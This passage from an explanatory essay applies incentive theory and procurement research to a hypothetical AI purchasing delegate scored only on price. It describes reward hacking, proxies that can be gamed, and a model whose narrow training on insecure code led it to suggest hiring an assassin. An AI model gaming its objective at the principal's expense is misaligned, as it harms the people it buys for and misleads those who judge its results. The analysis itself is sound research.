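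Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this theorem doesn't show that the outcome is bad. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. In the box example, the floor on quality keeps the surplus at 11. If quality could fall to zero, the surplus would too, and a box that contaminated the food would leave the buyer worse off than with no deal.

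Optimizing a bad proxy can help at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. When the system optimizes only the first two, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls. Optimizing any other pair also ends in a loss. The same could happen to a company that has been buying boxes of quality 9. As its delegate pushes the price down from 81 to 36, the surplus rises from 27 to 36, but by the time the price reaches 9, the surplus is back to 27. A successful first year of price cuts is therefore not enough reason to continue them for another year.

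Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose several fixes:

- The robot could hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, as when the delegate bargains over the price of an unchanged box. They admit that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown.
- The person could update the proxy regularly, each time including the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. This guarantees improvement only if the robot changes the world slowly and wastes nothing.
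- Combining both methods, and choosing at each step the attributes that matter most and least, leads to the best possible state.

The updates require the person to see the current state of every attribute, which is a serious difficulty for the food company because it learns about crushed boxes only after signing. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published a summary of the paper's reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which is favorable but includes a broader concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

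In a more recent extension, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. This assumption fits a packaging contract poorly, because two nearly identical boxes are worth nearly the same.

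Another of their theorems, more relevant here, covers an agent that is penalized for moving away from its starting behavior. Developers often add such a penalty when they train language models. Under a mild condition, optimizing even a proxy with very little information about the true goal can improve on the starting behavior, provided the optimization is weak enough.

The penalty also makes the strength of the incentive matter again. If a delegate has no effort cost and no goal except a low price, halving its reward for each cent saved changes nothing, because the lowest price still earns the most. Reducing b affects behavior only if something competes with the reward. This is tiredness for the manager, but for a delegate it can be a penalty on change, a value placed on quality or a scarce budget.

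### Incomplete contracts and reward hacking

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and some outcomes are impossible to describe clearly or prove in court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each of these reasons in the design of AI rewards. For example, a designer may omit a goal that no known training method can handle, just as a contract may omit a term that no court could verify. They conclude that incomplete rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

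They also apply the multitask result directly to AI. A designer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly but will struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers. The designer may therefore need to weaken the reward for speed, and in some cases should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether.

Law and custom limit the harm from gaps in human contracts by filling many of them. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention rotten peas, but the parties don't intend the buyer to pay for them. A person carrying boxes across a room will walk around a vase, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2018 that AI systems would need a way to consult these outside norms. Today's language models can infer many unstated wishes, but a delegate whose objective contains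 only the price gains nothing by acting on them.

Computer scientists study the same gap under the name reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition in 2022, according to *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025). They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Price fails this test in the box example because moving from q = 6 to q = 1 improves the price but reduces the surplus. A proxy that counts quality at half its value also fails, because the delegate then prefers q = 3 to q = 6.

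Avoiding reward hacking completely is very hard. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two of Skalse and colleagues' theorems, correcting the second. If an agent can vary its behavior continuously, any unhackable proxy that distinguishes between behaviors at all must rank them exactly as the true reward does. If the agent has a finite set of options, a less complete proxy can be unhackable, apart from a technical exception.

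Suppose the delegate may buy only boxes of quality 1, 3 or 6, and is scored on whether the box passes a strength test that only the box of quality 6 can pass. The score doesn't distinguish between the two weaker boxes, but it never favors a worse deal. If the seller adds a box of quality 10, which is worth 120 and costs 100, the score becomes hackable. The new box passes the test, so it scores higher than the box of quality 3, even though it yields a surplus of 20 instead of 27.

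However, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability doesn't tell us whether the behavior an agent settles on will be harmful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to a buyer's concerns. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference behavior, and it is hackable if optimizing it gives a worse true result than that reference. If last year's box had quality 3 and a surplus of 27, a delegate that values quality at half does no worse than last year, while one that minimizes price does much worse.

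The kind of error in the proxy also matters. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues that divides faulty proxies into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Counting quality at half its value would be misweighting. Scoring the thickness of the board instead of its strength would be an ontological error, and counting only the boxes that fail in the first month would be a scope error.

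### Where the analogy weakens

Price and quality do not always conflict. A supplier that controls its production carefully may waste less board and also make better boxes. Suppose the seller's cost is q² − 4q + 10, which falls until q = 2 and rises after that. A delegate that minimizes price now chooses q = 2 rather than the floor of 1, because the better box is cheaper. This yields a surplus of 18, compared with 54 at the best deal, q = 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that more of any attribute always uses up resources. Wang and Huang similarly find that when effort on a scored dimension also improves an unscored one, the distortion shrinks but usually remains.

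A good specification can remove the conflict. If the contract requires q = 6, minimizing the price gives the right deal. The requirement doesn't have to be perfect, since a floor of 5 gives a surplus of 35 and a floor of 4 gives 32. But it protects only the qualities it lists, and only if the delegate can't change it, for example by accepting a looser specification in return for a discount.

The delegate may also care about quality without being told to. Wang and Huang represent this with a number λ between 0 and 1, which measures how far the agent's behavior follows its score instead of the principal's goals. The agent gives an unscored dimension only a fraction 1 − λ of its true weight. In the box example, if the score counts only price, the delegate values quality at 12(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5 it chooses q = 3, as it would if the principal had scored quality at half its value.

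Wang and Huang prove that an agent falls short of the best allocation whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the principal cares about. They call this distortion inevitable, but it may be too small to matter. At λ = 0.1, the buyer in the box example loses only 1% of the surplus. They also argue that a single overall score makes the problem worse because it compresses many qualities into one number. But maximizing a single score gives the best deal if the score weights each quality correctly, as 12q − q² does.

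This built-in concern for quality resembles the unpaid motivation in the original theory. The home contractor did careful work without extra pay, but he was indifferent about how he divided his time, so even a tiny bonus for speed made him stop working carefully. A delegate would behave similarly if it used quality only to choose between offers at the same price. If it gives quality some weight in every decision, quality will decline gradually as the pressure to lower the price grows. If it refuses to buy boxes that would collapse, its concern works like a minimum-strength specification, even if the buyer didn't write one.

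Holmstrom and Milgrom treat the contractor's motivation as fixed, but training can change a model's motivation. Hadfield and Koh describe a language model that, after training to write insecure code, also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Training on one narrow task had changed its behavior in matters unrelated to code. Training a delegate on price might similarly weaken the concern for quality that would otherwise protect the buyer.

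## Experiments with paid workers and human negotiators

Researchers have tested the multitask prediction on factory workers, teachers, journal referees and nursing homes, with mixed results. The prediction is hard to test partly because researchers have to measure the unrewarded work, while the theory applies most clearly where the employer can't measure it. Workers who know that someone is checking this work may do it carefully even if nobody pays them to.

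### A bonus for quantity in five Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports on nine sessions run between 2009 and 2012 at five factories in Fujian province, where 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. The factories recorded how many units each worker finished, but they checked at most 5% of the goods for defects and didn't trace a defect to the person who had made it. To measure quality, the researchers' inspectors secretly checked every unit, out of sight or after hours. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

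A session usually lasted three days. After a baseline period, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24% above normal output. The other half received a letter that only encouraged hard work. In the next round the two groups swapped. In one session, where a normal day's pay was 60 to 65 yuan, the average bonus was 25 yuan.

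Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The defect figure comes from a model of the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record. They say the size of this number does not affect their results. The plain averages show a smaller increase of a third, from 1.2% of all possible defects with the letter to 1.6% with the bonus (p = 0.06).

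As a rough calculation, suppose each unit can have at most one defect. A worker who made 100 units with 1.2 defects makes 116 units with about 1.9 defects with the bonus. The employer gets 16 more units and 0.7 more defects, so before paying the bonus, it loses only if a defect costs at least about 25 times what a unit is worth. A badly packed wall clock is unlikely to cost that much, but an alarm that fails during a burglary might. Hong and colleagues likewise find that output net of defects rose. Their experiment supports the theory's prediction about quality, but the bonus may still have been worth paying.

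The effect also depended on how the factory normally paid its workers.

| Usual pay | Effect of the bonus on hourly output | Effect of the bonus on the defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +3.7% | No significant change |
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |

Hong and colleagues suggest that the workers on piece rates were already working near their limit. The bonus hardly changed their output, so it put little extra pressure on quality. Piece rates may still have lowered quality before the experiment began, because in the researchers' model a worker on a piece rate has already moved some effort from quality to quantity. The comparison between the two kinds of pay is also less reliable than the main result, because the researchers did not assign factories to either kind and the tasks differed.

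A test of an AI delegate could go wrong in the same way. If training has already taught a model to minimize price, telling it to bargain harder may change little. An experiment that varied only the instruction would then show almost no loss of quality, even though the training had caused a large one.

The encouraging letter by itself raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and the researchers estimated no accompanying rise in defects. The workers evidently had enough slack to speed up a little without becoming careless.

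### Studies in which quality held up

Several earlier experiments found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this was mainly because someone was monitoring the work. Hossain and List, two of those colleagues, had previously offered a quantity bonus at one of the same factories for tasks whose quality managers could see, and quality did not fall. In a well-known study of workers paid a piece rate to install car windshields, the workers had to redo any faulty installation at their own cost.

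In an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sandor at the *Journal of Public Economics*, referees were known to the editor but anonymous to the authors. The journal paid referees for submitting their reports before a deadline, and the reports came in much faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor were as good as before. The only other change was that their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter, which does not necessarily make them worse.

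*Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) found in laboratory and field experiments that temporary workers can do better work for a piece rate than for a fixed wage. The piece rate rewarded only quantity, yet quality rose too. The paper's explanation is that new workers don't know how well their employer can detect bad work. Paying by the piece would be unwise for an employer who couldn't detect it, so workers take the piece rate as a sign of good monitoring and are careful.

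This kind of inference could hurt a company that uses an AI delegate. A model that guesses at its principal's unstated wishes may read "get below 47 cents" as evidence that the company cares mostly about price. It might instead infer that the company has already settled the specification and has only the price left to negotiate. The worker experiments can't show which inference a model would make.

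Sometimes the tasks don't conflict. Hong and colleagues cite an Indian experiment in which performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom started from the case of teacher performance pay, and the harm its critics feared did not occur in this experiment. One possible reason is that children who read and calculate better also learn their other subjects more easily.

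### Nursing homes and published scores

A published score can have the same effect as a bonus. In April 2002 the American government began publishing selected measures of nursing-home quality, first in six pilot states and then nationwide. Families could compare homes on measures such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of each home, many of which the report cards left out.

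Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that nursing homes improved on the aspects of quality that report cards covered and got worse on the others. She found no evidence that the homes cut the resources they put into quality, so they seem to have redirected their effort. She also found that demand came to depend on the published measures, which gave the homes a reason to improve them. Other research on the same policy found little overall effect on quality or demand, although homes with more competitors improved more.

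In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit homes shifted toward the reported aspects of quality as much as for-profit homes did, even though nonprofits can't pay out profits to owners. She examined 5,434 homes, about a fifth of them nonprofit, that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. She compared reported with unreported aspects, pilot states with other states, and inspections before and after the change. She favors the explanation that a nonprofit wants to serve many residents as well as provide good care. When families choose by the published measures, improving those measures attracts more residents for the same money.

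The nonprofit result is useful for thinking about AI because the distortion occurred even without an owner who could pocket the gain, though the homes' managers still had careers and budgets to protect.

Shifting effort toward the published aspects may be an improvement if those aspects matter most to residents' health, and Lu avoids calling the shift a loss.

Scores can also mislead when the people or systems being scored choose their own cases. In testimony to the United States Senate, Lu (2023) described medical providers who select patients likely to improve their ratings. A purchasing delegate that can choose which contracts to renegotiate could similarly start with the suppliers who give way most easily. Its average discount would look excellent but be a poor guide to how it would do on harder contracts.

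If an agent knows when observation will end, observation does not protect quality for long. Nursing homes respond strongly to a central inspection in several core aspects of care, but nearly all of these responses disappear as soon as the inspection ends, according to *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*. The resulting ratings are therefore a poor guide to a home's usual quality. They still predict which homes are better than others, which may be all that a family or a buyer needs to choose.

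### What negotiators value besides the terms

These studies of workers and nursing homes didn't involve bargaining. Negotiation research has a similar measurement problem, because it has usually judged negotiators by the terms they obtained.

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, set out to measure the rest. They first asked students, members of the public and professional negotiators what mattered to them in a negotiation, and sorted the answers into 20 categories. Experts on negotiation theory then grouped the categories into four kinds of feeling. The researchers turned these into a questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, and tested it in two further studies. In the packaging negotiation, the four parts would cover matters such as these:

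- **Feelings about the outcome.** A supplier who had expected to lose the contract may be delighted with 47 cents, while one who had hoped for 52 may feel beaten.
- **Feelings about oneself.** The supplier's sales manager may feel that she lost face, or that she behaved in a way she isn't proud of.
- **Feelings about the process.** She may think that the buyer listened to her and was fair, or that it ignored everything except the price.
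- **Feelings about the relationship.** She may come away trusting the buyer and looking forward to the next contract, or hoping to replace it with another customer.

Together, these are called subjective value. Elfenbein and Curhan, in *The Effects of Subjective Value on Future Consequences*, contrast it with objective value, the explicit terms of the deal. Even the first part of the inventory concerns a feeling, so it can't replace a calculation of surplus. The inventory also doesn't measure the quality of the goods, so both sides could give high marks to a negotiation over boxes that later collapse.

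The inventory lets the food company measure part of the relationship on the day of signing. The company could ask its supplier to complete the inventory after each renewal, and might learn that its delegate had been insulting people. Rewarding the delegate for high marks would be riskier, because the easiest way to please a supplier is to pay it more. The supplier would also have a reason to praise a delegate that gives in.

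### Later consequences of the unscored part

Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, followed people who had negotiated job offers and compared the economic and subjective value of their deals as predictors of how they felt a year later. People who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and were less inclined to leave. The economic value of the deal had no apparent effect on any of these, even satisfaction with pay.

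The study measured intentions to leave rather than actual departures. It also didn't assign people to pleasant or unpleasant negotiations, so some of the link between the negotiation and later satisfaction could come from differences between employers or between employees. A considerate employer may both negotiate kindly and be good to work for, and a cheerful person may rate everything highly. The study found no effect of pay, but a survey can easily miss an effect that exists.

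Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, had people negotiate in two rounds. Those who came out of the first round with higher subjective value did better economically in the second, both individually and jointly with the other side, even after controlling for the economic results of the first round. Subjective value also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again, but economic performance did not. Here too, the researchers did not manipulate people's feelings, so some unmeasured skill or trait may have contributed to both rounds.

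For the food company, this would mean that a supplier's resentment in January could make the next renewal less profitable for both. A score based only on this year's price would miss that loss, and next year's score would include it without showing the cause. But neither study put negotiators under stronger pressure to win on price, so although the results suggest that the unscored part has value, they can't show that a price incentive would destroy it.

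### From people to AI delegates

The experiment is evidence that rewarding one result can reduce another that the agent knows is important but believes nobody will trace. The 72.4% rise in defects is not an estimate of how a price target would affect the quality of an AI delegate's deals, because the delegate can often use more computation where a factory worker has to choose between speed and care.

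But the studies in which visible quality held up may be too reassuring about AI delegates, which have no careers to protect. When managers can see quality, a human worker has reason to maintain it even without a bonus, because she may want a promotion or at least to keep her job. If the food company finds crushed boxes in the summer, it can complain to the AI's developer or switch to another product, but the delegate will behave differently next January only if someone puts the finding into its instructions, memory or training.

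The people who build and sell delegates do have careers and customers. A developer whose product appears in a public ranking of savings is in a similar position to a nursing home with a report card, so Lu's results are more relevant to the developer's choices than to the model's.

The counterparty may be a person too. A sales manager who feels cheated can give the food company lower priority in a shortage, whether she bargained with a person or with software. But the people in the job-offer and two-round studies negotiated with other people, and she may react differently to software. She might take a blunt message less personally, or she might resent that the buyer didn't send a person.

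## Records of lowest-price and scored procurement

Public authorities bought roads, uniforms and school meals on price alone long before anyone used AI to negotiate. In a lowest-price tender, an official writes a specification, opens the sealed bids on a set day and gives the contract to the cheapest qualified bidder. She may know that a slightly more expensive firm does better work, but the rules do not let her choose it. An AI delegate scored only on price is in much the same position.

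Legislators accept price-only awards because outsiders can easily check a price. Italy adopted rigid rules for public works in 1994, after large corruption scandals. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) reports that auctions decided only by price accounted for 82% of the value of contracts awarded between 2000 and 2006. But a supplier who expects to bribe the inspector can afford to bid low. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* warns that if nobody checks the work afterwards, strict award rules may just move the corruption to a later stage.

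### Who makes the lowest bid

The lowest bidder may be the most efficient supplier, as the buyer hopes, or the one who plans to deliver the least. If a specification for boxes gives their size but not their strength in damp conditions, a firm that uses lighter board can underbid one that doesn't. This can happen even when the buyer's agent neglects nothing, because the award rule itself favors suppliers who cut quality.

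Some bidders expect to renegotiate. Suppose a road repair will cost either 80 or 120, with equal chances, and nobody will know which until work begins. An established firm that has to finish the job needs a price of 100 to break even. A firm with few assets can abandon the job and lose only 10. At a price of 90, it earns 10 if the cost is low and loses 10 by abandoning the job if the cost is high, so it also breaks even, and it wins the auction. If the cost is high, the authority has to find another contractor or pay this one at least 110 to continue. Paying 110 brings the authority's average bill to 100, which cancels the 10 it saved at signing and leaves it with legal fees and weeks of delay as well.

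Other low bids are mistakes. Suppose every supplier's true cost is 100, but their estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of three estimates will average about 92, and the lowest of fifty about 78. Experienced bidders add a margin to protect themselves, but new ones may not. An AI delegate can ask fifty suppliers for quotes almost as easily as three, so it will find more suppliers who are efficient and more who have miscalculated, and it can't tell them apart by price alone.

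### Turin's switch to the lowest price

Before 2003, most Italian authorities awarded smaller works through average-bid auctions rather than to the lowest bidder. A formula rejected the largest discounts as not credible and chose a winner from closer to the middle, so firms tried to guess one another's bids, and cartels could manipulate the average. After a case involving about 95 firms became public, the Municipality of Turin switched to the lowest price in January 2003, and the surrounding County of Turin followed two months later. The central government challenged the change in court, which stopped other authorities from copying it until 2006.

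This allowed Decarolis to compare Turin with similar authorities that kept the old method. He studied simple works, mostly road repairs, with a reserve price between €300,000 and €5 million. The reserve price is the most the authority will pay, and firms bid a percentage discount from it. The table shows how much each outcome changed in Turin relative to the comparison authorities.

| Outcome | Municipality of Turin | County of Turin |
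|---|---|---|
| Winning discount | Up by 12–14% of the reserve price | Up by about 8% |
| Cost overrun | Up by 4–7% of the reserve price | About a third as large, not statistically significant |
| Delay in finishing | Up by 19–39% of the contract time | About a third as large, not statistically significant |
| Time from opening bids to award | Up by 24–34 days | Up by 35–59 days |

For a municipal job with a reserve price of €1 million, the winning discount rose by about €130,000, but the later overrun rose by about €60,000. Decarolis's estimates imply that the city lost between a third and a half of its initial savings, although his abstract says at least half. Either way, the city paid less than before. Whether it benefited overall depends on the cost of the delays to drivers and on the quality of the work, including how long the road lasted, which he could not observe.

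Part of the larger discount probably came from breaking up the cartels, so a buyer whose suppliers already compete would likely save less by switching to lowest-price awards.

The County's better results may be due to more careful checking. Authorities can ask a low bidder to justify its costs and reject the bid if it can't. In a later sample of Italian lowest-price auctions, they excluded the bid with the largest discount about 10% of the time. The County spent longer on these checks, and its overruns and delays rose less. Its initial savings were also smaller, perhaps because bidders who expect a careful check don't bid as low. But Decarolis notes that Italian counties have less money to cover overruns, which may also make them firmer with contractors.

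He also describes two earlier American studies with similar findings. One, of 93 long-term contracts under which electric utilities bought power, found that lowest-price auctions made a breach of contract 50% more likely than negotiation did. The other, of 378 construction contracts in New York, found that a policy of splitting projects among many smaller competing contractors increased overruns and delays.

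Rejecting the lowest bid automatically is a poor remedy. Decarolis (2017), in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*, estimated that average-bid auctions fail to select the lowest bidder in two thirds of cases. These auctions protect the buyer from reckless firms by making the award close to a lottery, which also removes much of the reward for efficiency.

### When private buyers prefer to negotiate

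Private buyers can choose how to award a contract, and many avoid auctions. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, examined private building contracts awarded in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Buyers negotiated almost half of the non-residential projects with a contractor instead of putting them out to bid. Their choices suggest that auctions work poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete or few bidders are available. Auctions may also discourage the buyer and contractor from talking, so the buyer loses the contractor's advice on the design.

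The study examined which method buyers chose but did not measure how well the buildings turned out. Its conclusion therefore depends on these buyers knowing their own interests, which is plausible for firms spending their own money. Some, though, may have negotiated with a familiar contractor out of habit.

An earlier model by Bajari and Tadelis helps explain the pattern. For a simple project, the buyer should pay for a detailed design and agree a fixed price. For a complex one, the buyer should spend less on the design and reimburse the contractor's costs, because the plans will change anyway and, under a fixed price, every change would lead to an argument about money.

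An AI delegate could move purchasing toward negotiation or toward auctions. It can discuss a box design with a supplier at any hour, while an auction prevents that discussion. But if the delegate has a price target, its easiest method is to send the same fixed specification to every supplier on a list and take the lowest bid. This is probably fine for standard cardboard boxes. For a new kind of packaging, the food company might save a few cents and never learn that a different shape would need half as much board.

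### How a scoring auction works

A buyer can keep competitive bidding but use a scoring auction, which ranks bids by a published formula that combines price with other terms.

Suppose the food company receives two bids for a trial order. Bid A costs 80 (in thousands of dollars) and has a quality rating of 5. Bid B costs 95 and has a rating of 8. A wins on price. If each quality point is worth 6 to the company, however, the scores are:

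- A: 6 × 5 − 80 = −50
- B: 6 × 8 − 95 = −47

B wins because its extra quality is worth 18 and its price is only 15 higher. B is the better deal whenever a quality point is worth more than 5, so the company would have made the same choice with an estimate of 5.5 or 10.

The economist Yeon-Koo Che analyzed such auctions in 1993, in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*. Suppose the score is s(q) − p, where p is the price and s(q) is the credit the formula gives for quality q. A supplier who decides to reach a score of S with quality q has to charge

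p = s(q) − S

If producing that quality costs c(q), its profit on winning is

s(q) − c(q) − S

Whatever score S the supplier aims for, its best quality q is the one that maximizes s(q) − c(q), because S does not depend on q. The supplier can work this out from the scoring formula and its own costs, without knowing anything about its rivals. Competition affects only S, which determines how much of the gain the supplier has to pass on to the buyer through a lower price.

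If the formula gives quality its true value, each supplier offers the quality that creates the largest total surplus given its own costs. The buyer doesn't need to know those costs or specify a quality level.

### Why the best score may undervalue quality

A scoring formula that uses the buyer's true values maximizes total surplus, but it may leave much of that surplus with an efficient supplier. Che showed that the buyer can often do better by giving quality less credit than it is worth.

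Suppose a unit of quality is worth 12 to the buyer. Producing quality q costs an efficient supplier q², as in the earlier box example, and costs its only rival 1.5q². The contract requires a quality of at least 1. The scoring formula gives w for each unit of quality, and the winner must match the best score the rival could offer without making a loss.

| Credit per unit of quality (w) | Winning quality | Price | Buyer's surplus | Winner's profit | Total surplus |
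|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (price only) | 1 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 | 12 | 24 | 3 | 27 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 27 | 27 | 6.75 | 33.75 |
| 12 (the true value) | 6 | 48 | 24 | 12 | 36 |

At the true value of 12, the rival's best offer is a quality of 4 at a cost of 24, which scores 48 − 24 = 24. The efficient supplier offers a quality of 6, worth 72, so it can charge 48 and still match that score. At w = 9, its advantage adds less to its score, so it has to give up more of its profit. The buyer receives a lower-quality box but gains 3 overall.

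The efficient supplier's profit in this example is w²/12. Raising w from 9 to 12 adds 2.25 to the total surplus but 5.25 to the supplier's profit, so the buyer loses 3. If the two suppliers had identical costs, competition would eliminate the profit and the best w would be the true value of 12.

Che's buyer can measure quality perfectly and weakens the reward for it to save money, whereas an employer may weaken an incentive so that workers don't neglect unmeasured work. The result gives little support to price-only scoring (w = 0), which yields less than half the buyer's surplus of any other weight in the table.

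The buyer has to commit to the scoring formula before suppliers bid. Once the bids are in, it would prefer to choose by its true values, and suppliers who expect this will ignore the published weights. A purchasing manager who often overrules the score will therefore find it hard to use Che's formula, which gives quality less weight than the buyer really does.

### Scored contracts in practice

Highway departments in the United States score some contracts on completion time because roadworks delay drivers. Each contractor bids a price and a number of days, and the department adds a fixed amount to the price for each day. For example, if a day of disruption costs drivers $10,000, a bid of $5 million and 200 days counts as $7 million. A bid of $5.3 million and 150 days counts as $6.8 million and wins.

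In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (2011), Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari studied highway contracts awarded by the California Department of Transportation between 2003 and 2008. They found that contractors finished 30–40% faster than on otherwise similar projects when the department scored bids on time as well as price, and that the benefit to drivers exceeded the contracts' extra cost. Days are unusually easy to score because anyone can count them, but a formula based on price and days gives no credit for a road surface that lasts, so the department still has to protect durability through specifications and inspection.

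Safety and workmanship are harder to score than days, but an Italian company scored them using its suppliers' records. Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, studied a buyer that had awarded contracts on price alone and then began to score past performance as well. An earlier version of the same title, by Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini (2016), describes the buyer as a large utility company. The company's auditors checked whether suppliers met particular safety and quality standards, and the results affected the suppliers' chances of winning later contracts. Compliance rose from 25% of the audited items to 90%.

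The company's own output also improved, which would be surprising if suppliers had improved only what the auditors checked, as the nursing homes showed can happen. The gains lasted, extended to all suppliers and cost the buyer almost nothing. This is strong evidence that a buyer can raise quality without paying much more for it, though it comes from a single company that was willing to pay for audits. The initial rate of 25% also left a lot of room for improvement, so a buyer whose suppliers already met most of its standards would gain less.

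### Gaming the score

A scoring formula can only use what the buyer knows or the bidder promises, and suppliers exploit both. Susan Athey and Jonathan Levin's *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (2001) describes an example from American timber sales. The government is the seller, so the highest score wins. Each logging company bids a price for each species of tree, and the Forest Service ranks the bids using its own estimates of how much of each species the forest contains. The winner then pays for the timber it actually cuts.

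Suppose the Forest Service estimates 50 units of fir and 50 of pine, but a bidder knows there are really 40 of fir and 60 of pine. A bid of $100 per unit for each species scores $10,000, which is also what the bidder would pay. A bid of $180 for fir and $20 for pine also scores $10,000, but the bidder would pay only $8,400. Athey and Levin found that real bidders skewed their prices in the direction expected of bidders with such private knowledge.

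Bidders can similarly gain by promising a completion time they don't expect to meet. Suppose the highway department's formula counts each day as $10,000, but the contract charges only $4,000 for each day of delay. A contractor who expects to need 200 days can promise 150, which improves its score by $500,000 and costs it $200,000 in penalties. To remove this incentive, the department has to charge at least as much for each day of delay as the formula counts for each day. In the Italian contracts Decarolis studied, penalties for delay were generally very small, and authorities rarely enforced them. Adding completion time to the score would have achieved little there without stricter enforcement.

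Scoring past performance, as the Italian utility did, makes empty promises less useful because the rating depends on work already delivered. It also puts a supplier with no record at a disadvantage, unless the buyer gives newcomers a reasonable starting score.

### European rules on price and quality

Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2.6 trillion a year on purchases, or 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. The main law is still Directive 2014/24/EU, which tells authorities to choose the "most economically advantageous tender" but lets them identify that tender by price alone. They don't have to explain this choice, as Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) notes, although the directive allows individual countries to restrict the practice. *Public procurement to focus on long-term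 value, instead of short-term price tag* (2026), from the environmental group ECOS, says that more than 60% of public contracts have gone to the cheapest offer under these rules.

Authorities that use several criteria normally have to publish the weights in advance. They must also word the criteria so that they can check what bidders tell them.

The directive has a separate safeguard against abnormally low tenders but sets no numerical threshold for them. The authority must ask the bidder to explain any price that looks abnormally low. An efficient production method is a good explanation. The authority may reject the tender if the evidence doesn't account for the price, and must reject it if the price is low because the bidder breaks environmental, social or labor law. In principle, this separates efficient suppliers from reckless ones, but it works only if the authority has staff who can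 judge the bidder's explanation.

On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Public Procurement Act. Quality would normally have to count for at least 30% of the score, or 50% in labor-intensive contracts. An authority could still award a contract on price alone if the specification or the contract conditions ensured sufficient quality. That exception makes sense for standard boxes, since a minimum quality requirement can achieve most of what scoring quality would.

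Ministers debated the proposal on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). In *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, Jones Day considers adoption unlikely before late 2027. The rules would apply only two years after entering into force, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. The quality minimum may still change. Clifford Chance reported in July, from a leaked draft, that the Commission's internal review board had objected to it. The firm expected the minimum to matter mostly for smaller contracts, because large ones usually score quality already.

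A minimum weight also says less than it seems to, because a percentage does not fix how much money a quality point is worth. One common formula gives the cheapest bid all the price points and gives the others a share in proportion to how close they come. With 70 points for price and 30 for quality, and quality rated out of 10, the two bids for the packaging order would score as follows:

- A: 70 + 15 = 85
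- B: 70 × 80/95 + 24 = 83

A wins, although B is the better deal for a buyer who values a quality point at 6. Between these two bids, a point is effectively worth only about 4 under the formula. Now suppose a third supplier bids 64 for a box with a quality rating of 0. It scores 70 and loses, but its low price reduces A's score to 71.0 and B's to 71.2, so B now wins because of an offer the buyer never wanted. Suppliers facing this formula would have to guess one another's prices before choosing their quality, which Che's formula makes unnecessary.

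In the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026), a coalition of campaigners and trade unions objects that working conditions, environmental effects, innovation and a preference for European goods would all compete for the same 30% of the score. A buyer could meet that minimum without scoring how long the product lasts, or without scoring how the people who make it are treated.

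Loyens & Loeff report that the proposal would allow later changes of up to 15% of the initial contract value without new competition. Clifford Chance gives the current limits as 10% for goods and services and 15% for construction. Some allowance is necessary because projects change, but it gives low bidders who plan to renegotiate a little more room to recover what they gave away in their bids.

### What an AI buyer can use

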